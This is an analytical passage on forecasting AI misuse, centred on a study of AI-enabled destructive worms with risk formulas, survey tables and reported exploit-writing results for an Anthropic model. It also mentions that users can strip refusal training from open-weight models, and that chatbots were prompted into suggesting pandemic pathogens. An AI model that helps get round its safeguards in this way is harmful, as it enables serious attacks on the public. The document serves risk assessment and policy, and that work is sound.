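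However, capability is the only part of the forecast that has clearly sped up. Companies still take months to install fixes, and there is no sign that people's willingness to commit crimes is growing as fast as AI capability. The delays in Bellovin's list are therefore a poor guide to when AI will gain a capability, but they may still be relevant to how long people take to find a use for it.

**AI can repair old software as well as attack it.** In 1972, Anderson saw little chance of securing a large system after it was built, and for the next 50 years rewriting one usually cost too much. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reports that AI translated Bun, a widely used programming tool, into a safer language in less than two weeks. If such rewrites become routine, defenders will have an option they didn't have against the worms. Rescorla is cautious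 because people can't easily review so much new code, and he thinks attackers have the advantage for now.

**AI companies can watch their users and cut them off.** They can do this when a model is hosted, meaning it runs on the company's own computers. The managers of the ARPANET had similar power over their network, but the internet's inventors had no such power over the public internet. In both hosted AI and the ARPANET, outsiders have been able to get in without revealing who they were. In 1973 some dialled in to the ARPANET without giving a name, and in 2026 others used stolen AI keys.

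Open-weight models are more like the public internet. Rescorla notes that a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. Users can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests with little loss of ability, and versions without those refusals are already widely available. He concludes that there is no practical way to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI. The history of encryption, which Vermeer calls a cautionary tale, supports this conclusion. For years the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but determined foreigners got it anyway. The weakened versions that companies made for export left security holes that experts were still finding in 2023.

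Monitoring users can still prevent a lot of harm from people who aren't determined. Rescorla expects restrictions on the big platforms could significantly reduce the number of fake sexual images, because making them would take more effort. That seems likely for casual users of Grok but less certain for committed ones, since some research on the closure of Mr. Deepfakes, a large site for such material, found that its users moved elsewhere and total activity didn't fall.

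The restrictions mostly just delay skilled attackers. The best Chinese models, which are open-weight, have historically been six months to a year behind the best hosted models, and Rescorla cites tests in which two recent Chinese models were competitive on some tasks. An attacker also needs expensive hardware to run the largest open-weight models. A forecaster who expects a company's safeguards to stop a skilled group should say for how long, and a year is probably near the upper end.

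## Making a misuse forecast, with AI-enabled worms as the worked case

Half the marks in the table of 18 forecasts were "unstated", so a forecaster could improve on most of them just by filling in the blanks. The errors suggest eight steps:

1. State the new capability as a test result that someone could check.
2. List who would have it, and roughly how many of them there are.
3. Estimate separately how likely they are to use it.
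4. Find the hardest part of the attack, and any enablers it needs.
5. Look up how often this kind of attack has happened.
6. Allow for what defenders will do.
7. Give a range for the harm.
8. Set a date and resolution criteria.

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, took most of these steps in their study of worms. They estimated that worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroy or lock data, would do roughly $1 billion to $10 billion more damage a year if AI made the hardest part of building one much easier. The estimate is very uncertain, but they show their working, so readers can see which guesses affect it most.

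### A capability that someone could test

A forecast that begins "once AI is good at hacking" has no clear starting point. Halstead and Righetti start from a particular kind of exploit, which they call an elite exploit. It has four features:

- It works without the victim doing anything, such as opening an email.
- It lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer from a distance.
- It gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers.
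- It works against software on more than 10 million systems.

EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit used in the worms of 2017, had all four. A study would show "Elite Exploit Uplift" if it found that a quarter of individual professional hackers, given access to the best AI models, can find a suitable flaw and write an elite exploit for it in three months of full-time work. The default assumption is that the models are open-weight and have no safeguards.

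This definition is good because it specifies the task, the people, the time and the success rate, but testing it would be expensive. A study with 20 hackers would take five years of skilled labour in total, and if five of them succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. AI companies will probably run cheaper tests, such as having a model attack software on its own, and someone will have to judge what the results imply about people using the model.

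### The hardest part of a worm

Halstead and Righetti chose elite exploits because they think writing one is harder than building the rest of a worm. Prices support this. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while the part of a worm that locks or wipes files sells for about $1,000. There are so many lone hackers that the price of elite exploits would soon collapse if they could write them.

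Elite exploits are also rare in real attacks. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to help sort a Google list of flaws that attackers had exploited before the software's maker knew of them. They found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025, and could not trace any of the attacks to a lone hacker. Nobody outside the project has checked the sorting.

A worm that only destroys data needs few enablers, because its author doesn't have to sell anything or collect a payment. But if a patch already exists, the author has to finish the worm before most people install the patch, which may be why no amateur managed to use EternalBlue for a destructive worm in 2017.

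The choice of bottleneck could still be wrong. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that change their own code after release, and acknowledge that these might become dangerous before AI can write elite exploits. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that tailors its attack to each computer. According to Scientific American, the prototype doesn't depend on a single weakness and ran only in an isolated virtual environment. If such a worm works on real networks, an attacker could use many ordinary flaws instead of one elite exploit, and a company that tested only for elite exploits would miss the danger. A forecaster should therefore list other routes to the same harm and estimate the chance that one of them becomes feasible first.

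### Who would release one

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates of willingness and also ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, paid them an average of about $700, and gave them a 16-page version of the study without the estimates. In July and August 2025, 21 people answered, 13 of them superforecasters and eight of them cybersecurity experts. When they asked again in December and January, 17 people answered, including only four experts.

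Respondents in the later round estimated how likely it was that at least one attacker of each kind would release a data-damaging worm within a year, if able to. The table gives their median answers.

| Kind of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
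| State with a team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State with a team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Everyone agrees that at least one of roughly a million hobbyists would do it. Estimates of the chance that a team of ten, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist group, would do it range from 4% to 90%.

Halstead and Righetti reason that some criminal groups were very likely able to release destructive worms between 1998 and 2008, but none is known to have released one that it expected to do damage on a national scale. Criminal groups have good reason to avoid the police attention such an attack would bring. As a check, Halstead and Righetti note that such groups are 10 to 100 times rarer than lone hackers. If the groups were just as inclined to attack, this would imply a 2% to 17% chance of an attack each year.

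The historical record fits Halstead and Righetti's estimate of 4% better than it fits 90%. However, their range of 2% to 5% is oddly narrow given their low confidence in the estimate, and their own check goes well above it. The survey doesn't show why people disagreed, because respondents did not see Halstead and Righetti's reasoning and had no chance to discuss their answers. Some may have been thinking of ordinary ransomware gangs whose worm spreads out of control. Halstead and Righetti now think it would be better to show respondents the full study, even at the risk of influencing them.

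### The calculation

The risk model has two formulas:

chance of an attack = 1 − ∏(1 − capability × willingness)

expected damage = chance of an attack × damage per attack

For each kind of attacker, capability times willingness gives the chance of an attack in a year, and one minus that is the chance of no attack. The symbol ∏ means multiplying these chances of no attack, which gives the chance that nobody attacks. The model covers only the first big worm of the year.

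Capability has two parts, writing the exploit and doing the rest of the work. The table uses Halstead and Righetti's median estimates and assumes no further progress in AI.

| Kind of attacker | Can write the exploit | Can do the rest | Willing | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of ten | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
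| State with 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State with 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The chance that nobody attacks in a given year is 0.99993 × 0.9992 × 0.987 × 0.972, or about 95.8%, so the chance of an attack is 4.2%. If an attack costs $10 billion, the expected damage is $420 million a year. Nearly all the risk comes from states, because the actors most willing to attack are unable to.

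The next table shows what AI might change. Its values are assumptions chosen to show how the model works, whereas Halstead and Righetti asked respondents how capable each group would be with the uplift. In the middle column, AI helps with the exploit, and a quarter of individual professionals and all teams and states can write it. In the last column, AI also helps with the rest of the work, so half of individual professionals and every team of ten can do that work.

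| | No new AI | AI helps with the exploit | AI helps with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professional | 0.007% | 1.7% | 10.6% |
| Team of ten | 0.08% | 1.3% | 4% |
| State with 100 | 1.3% | 4% | 4% |
| State with 1,000 | 2.9% | 3% | 3% |
| **Any of them** | **4.2%** | **9.7%** | **20%** |
| Expected damage at $10 billion per attack | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The marginal risk is about $550 million a year if AI helps only with the exploit and $1.6 billion if it helps with everything. Halstead and Righetti think an AI model that could write elite exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, since all of them depend on general programming ability. If so, the last column is more realistic.

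The disagreement about willingness affects the forecast even more. Replacing 4% with the experts' 60% for teams of ten raises the total in the middle column from 10% to 27%, and using the superforecasters' 90% raises it to 36%. Better evidence about what criminal gangs and terrorist groups want would therefore improve the forecast more than another test of AI models.

The model also handles large groups badly because it treats everyone in a group as equally capable. A capability of 2% then means a 2% chance that all the individual professionals can build a worm and a 98% chance that none can. But by definition, a quarter of them have the uplift. If 8% of that quarter can also do everything else a worm requires, then 2% of all individual professionals, or 200 to 2,000 people, can build one.

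The chance that at least one of these people is willing follows from the 85% for the whole group. If there is a 15% chance that nobody in the whole group is willing, the chance that nobody in a random 2% of it is willing is 0.15^0.02, or 96.3%. That leaves a 3.7% chance of an attack, about twice the 1.7% in the table. With AI helping with everything, the chance is 21%, compared with 10.6%. Both results assume that skilled hackers are as willing as the rest of the group, which may be wrong, because they have more to lose. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

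### Checking the result against history

Two data-damaging worms have each done at least $1 billion in damage since 2009, a base rate of about 13% a year. Both used the same leaked exploit within seven weeks of each other, so it may be fairer to count them as one event, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Halstead and Righetti's annual figure of 4.2% is reasonably close to that. They put the average damage at around $1 billion a year.

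Putting the experts' median answers through the same formula gives 38% a year without any new AI, and the superforecasters' medians give 26%. If the true chance had been 38% a year since 2009, there would have been less than a 1% chance of seeing such attacks in only one year. Multiplying medians is cruder than Halstead and Righetti's method, which used thousands of random draws from each range of estimates. But the result shows why a forecaster should compare the final number with the historical record, even if every input seemed reasonable.

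Respondents also directly estimated the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. The median expert estimate was 41% if the uplift had happened, 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster estimate was 15%, three times the figure without it. This puts the estimates without the uplift at about 12% and 5%, much closer to the base rate than the formula's results.

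Respondents' estimates of the total damage from all such worms in 2026 were much higher. The uplift raised the median expert's estimate from $15 billion to $67 billion and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. They still mention the resulting "tens of billions of dollars" in their abstract, where readers will probably give the number more weight than it deserves. The roughly three- to fivefold increases are more trustworthy than the totals, because someone who overstates both figures by the same factor still gets the ratio right.

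### What defenders would do

The formula assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, so it overstates the damage if they do. Halstead and Righetti, who discuss defence separately, expect AI to help both sides find flaws. They also expect it to help attackers write exploits and defenders write patches, but to help less with getting patches installed. They therefore think the risk would rise in the first two weeks to three months after the release of a more capable model. After perhaps six to twelve months, defenders would start to benefit from new software that AI had checked before it went on sale. They don't know whether the long-term risk would be higher or lower than today's.

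The length of the dangerous period depends on the software. After attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, 80% of servers had the patch within ten days. Healey's average time for organisations to install fixes was 243 days. A forecast about "widely used software" in general could be badly wrong in either direction, so it is better to name a product or give separate estimates for fast and slow patching.

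The survey compared open-weight release with two more cautious policies. One was to keep the model on the company's computers and train it to refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give vetted defenders, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, a four-month head start before an open-weight release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but individual answers varied widely. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and many expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers.

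### How bad a worm could be

Halstead and Righetti calculate the damage WannaCry would have done if its early growth had continued, but they reject the result. The worm was doubling about every 1.2 hours before Marcus Hutchins stopped it. Another 13 hours at that rate would have taken it to all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers and, at the same cost per computer, caused $3.9 trillion in damage. But a worm slows down as it runs out of new targets, and people disconnect their machines. Also, a company that has already shut down because a tenth of its computers are locked loses much less when the rest are locked too. Tippett's 1991 forecasts of exponential virus growth failed partly for the same reason.

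They rely more on a 2019 model by the insurance market Lloyd's, which starts with companies instead of computers. Lloyd's estimated how many companies in each industry a worm would infect, how far it would spread inside each company, and how much revenue those companies would lose, then added the losses of their customers and suppliers. In its three scenarios, the worm infects about 15% of a typical victim's computers and costs the world between $85 billion and $193 billion. That is roughly $2,700 per infected computer, compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya.

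The two models complement each other. Lloyd's modeled the damage in far more detail but did not estimate how likely anyone was to cause it, describing its scenarios only as unlikely but plausible. Its attacker is a criminal syndicate, and Halstead and Righetti doubt that such a group could get the exploits or would choose a worm over more targeted attacks. A company that used only the Lloyd's figures could end up planning in detail for an attack that nobody wants to carry out.

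Halstead and Righetti put the rough upper limit on damage at about $150 billion. They give the lower limit as $10 billion in their chapter on damage but use $1 billion in the risk calculation. In the example where AI helps with everything, the expected damage is $200 million a year using the $1 billion figure and $30 billion a year using the $150 billion figure.

### The dates that Claude Mythos overtook

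Survey respondents also estimated when AI would reach Elite Exploit Uplift. Halstead and Righetti report median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters in their summary, but 2032 and 2030 in a later chapter. Anthropic developed Claude Mythos in early 2026, before Halstead and Righetti had finished the study.

When the survey began, AI models were already good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, but when Anthropic asked it to write exploits for them, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. In another test, it wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

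By mid-2026, none of Mythos's published exploits had all four features of an elite exploit. The closest gave complete control of computers running the FreeBSD operating system, but it put far fewer than 10 million users' machines at risk. The tests had been run by expert teams with large computing budgets, whereas the definition requires that moderately skilled hackers be able to succeed, and Anthropic had at first given Mythos to only about 150 vetted organisations. The forecasts of 2029 and 2031 could therefore still be right. But Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative, and can't rule out that an open-weight version of Mythos without safeguards would already meet the definition.

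Forecasters could have reduced this problem by giving separate dates for when AI would find flaws, when it would exploit them, and when ordinary hackers would have that ability. By late 2025, AI had largely achieved the first. A forecaster could also decide in advance which test results would trigger a new forecast. Mythos's Firefox results would have been an obvious trigger, since the success rate had previously been almost zero.

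The damage forecasts are harder to score. Survey respondents forecast damage in 2026 under two assumptions, one that AI had stopped improving and the other that it had reached the uplift by the end of 2025. Neither happened, so nobody can strictly score the answers, however many worms appear in 2026. A forecaster who wants a score should also ask a question that will definitely have an answer, such as whether a worm will infect at least a million computers by the end of 2027, according to a named organisation. Counts of infected computers are poor measures of harm, but people can usually agree on them sooner than on the cost.

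### Whether the numbers are worth having

Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. Halstead and Righetti accept this objection, and their own study is open to it. The later round of their survey had four experts, chosen partly because they were easy to reach, and some experts had also commented on drafts. The study's final ranges span a factor of 10 to 100. More detail would not necessarily help, because every extra quantity is another chance to make a mistake or choose a convenient value.

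They reply that unquantified judgments are biased too, and that numbers at least show where people disagree. In the results for teams of ten hackers, for example, some people put the chance of such an attack at 4% and others at 90%. Nobody would have noticed that gap if everyone had written that the attack was "possible".

A rough estimate can also be enough to make a decision. A California law on advanced AI sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. Almost any worm in Halstead and Righetti's range would pass the California threshold, so a more precise estimate would add little to that judgment. It is much less clear whether one would pass OpenAI's threshold.

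Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a method that needs no probabilities. Someone who wants to know whether people will misuse an AI system in a particular way asks three questions in order:

| Stage | Question | Ways to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Experts or other AI models try to make it |
| Performance | How well does it do it? | Standard tests, experiments, comparison with existing tools |
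| Observed use | Do people use it for this? | Monitoring of users, investigations, databases of incidents |

Asking the questions in order keeps people from inferring a large threat from one success. In 2023, students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explain how to make them. This result answered the first question and attracted attention from policymakers and the press. But the exercise did not test whether the chatbots were more useful than a search engine, and later studies that made such comparisons had less clear results.

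The performance stage can also show that a risk is more serious than it sounds. In one experiment, researchers sent 7,132 American state legislators letters written by people and by AI. The legislators replied to the AI's letters only slightly less often, so someone could evidently fake public opinion cheaply.

A negative answer at the first stage is less reliable, because a better prompt or extra tools might reveal an ability that the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. This problem is a good reason to leave a safety margin when a model comes close to doing something dangerous.

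The recommendation for the last stage is to record what people did, who they were and how often they did it, since all three can differ from what analysts expected. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide from the police.

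The framework is easier to use than the worm model and better suited to common crimes, for which evidence of actual use soon accumulates. It works less well for rare disasters. Mythos's exploits are evidence of plausibility, and a study of Elite Exploit Uplift would measure performance, but a forecast of a $100 billion worm is only useful before anyone has used one. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how willing attackers are to use it, and the framework gives no way to turn that estimate into an amount of harm.

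### The same steps for voice-cloning fraud

For calls that imitate a relative in trouble, the capability test could measure how often people mistake a voice cloned from a short recording for that of someone they know. Many of the likely attackers already commit telephone fraud, so there is little doubt that they are willing, and a forecaster should ask how many more calls they would make and how many more victims would pay. The bottleneck is probably getting the money out, as it was for the criminals who imitated Italy's defence minister, so the number of available bank accounts may matter more than the quality of the voice. The base rate should come from all frauds in which callers pose as relatives, including those without AI, because victims often can't tell how the caller produced the voice. As defences, banks can delay unusual payments, and families can agree on a password. The forecaster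 should estimate how much more would be lost than fraudsters would have stolen anyway, and give a range because many victims never report the crime. A checkable forecast could be, "Police in a named country will report at least 50% more losses to callers posing as relatives in 2028 than in 2026, probability 30%." The 30% is a placeholder. Even if losses rose that much, this would not prove that AI caused the increase, so the forecaster should also compare these losses with those from frauds in which a familiar voice doesn't help.
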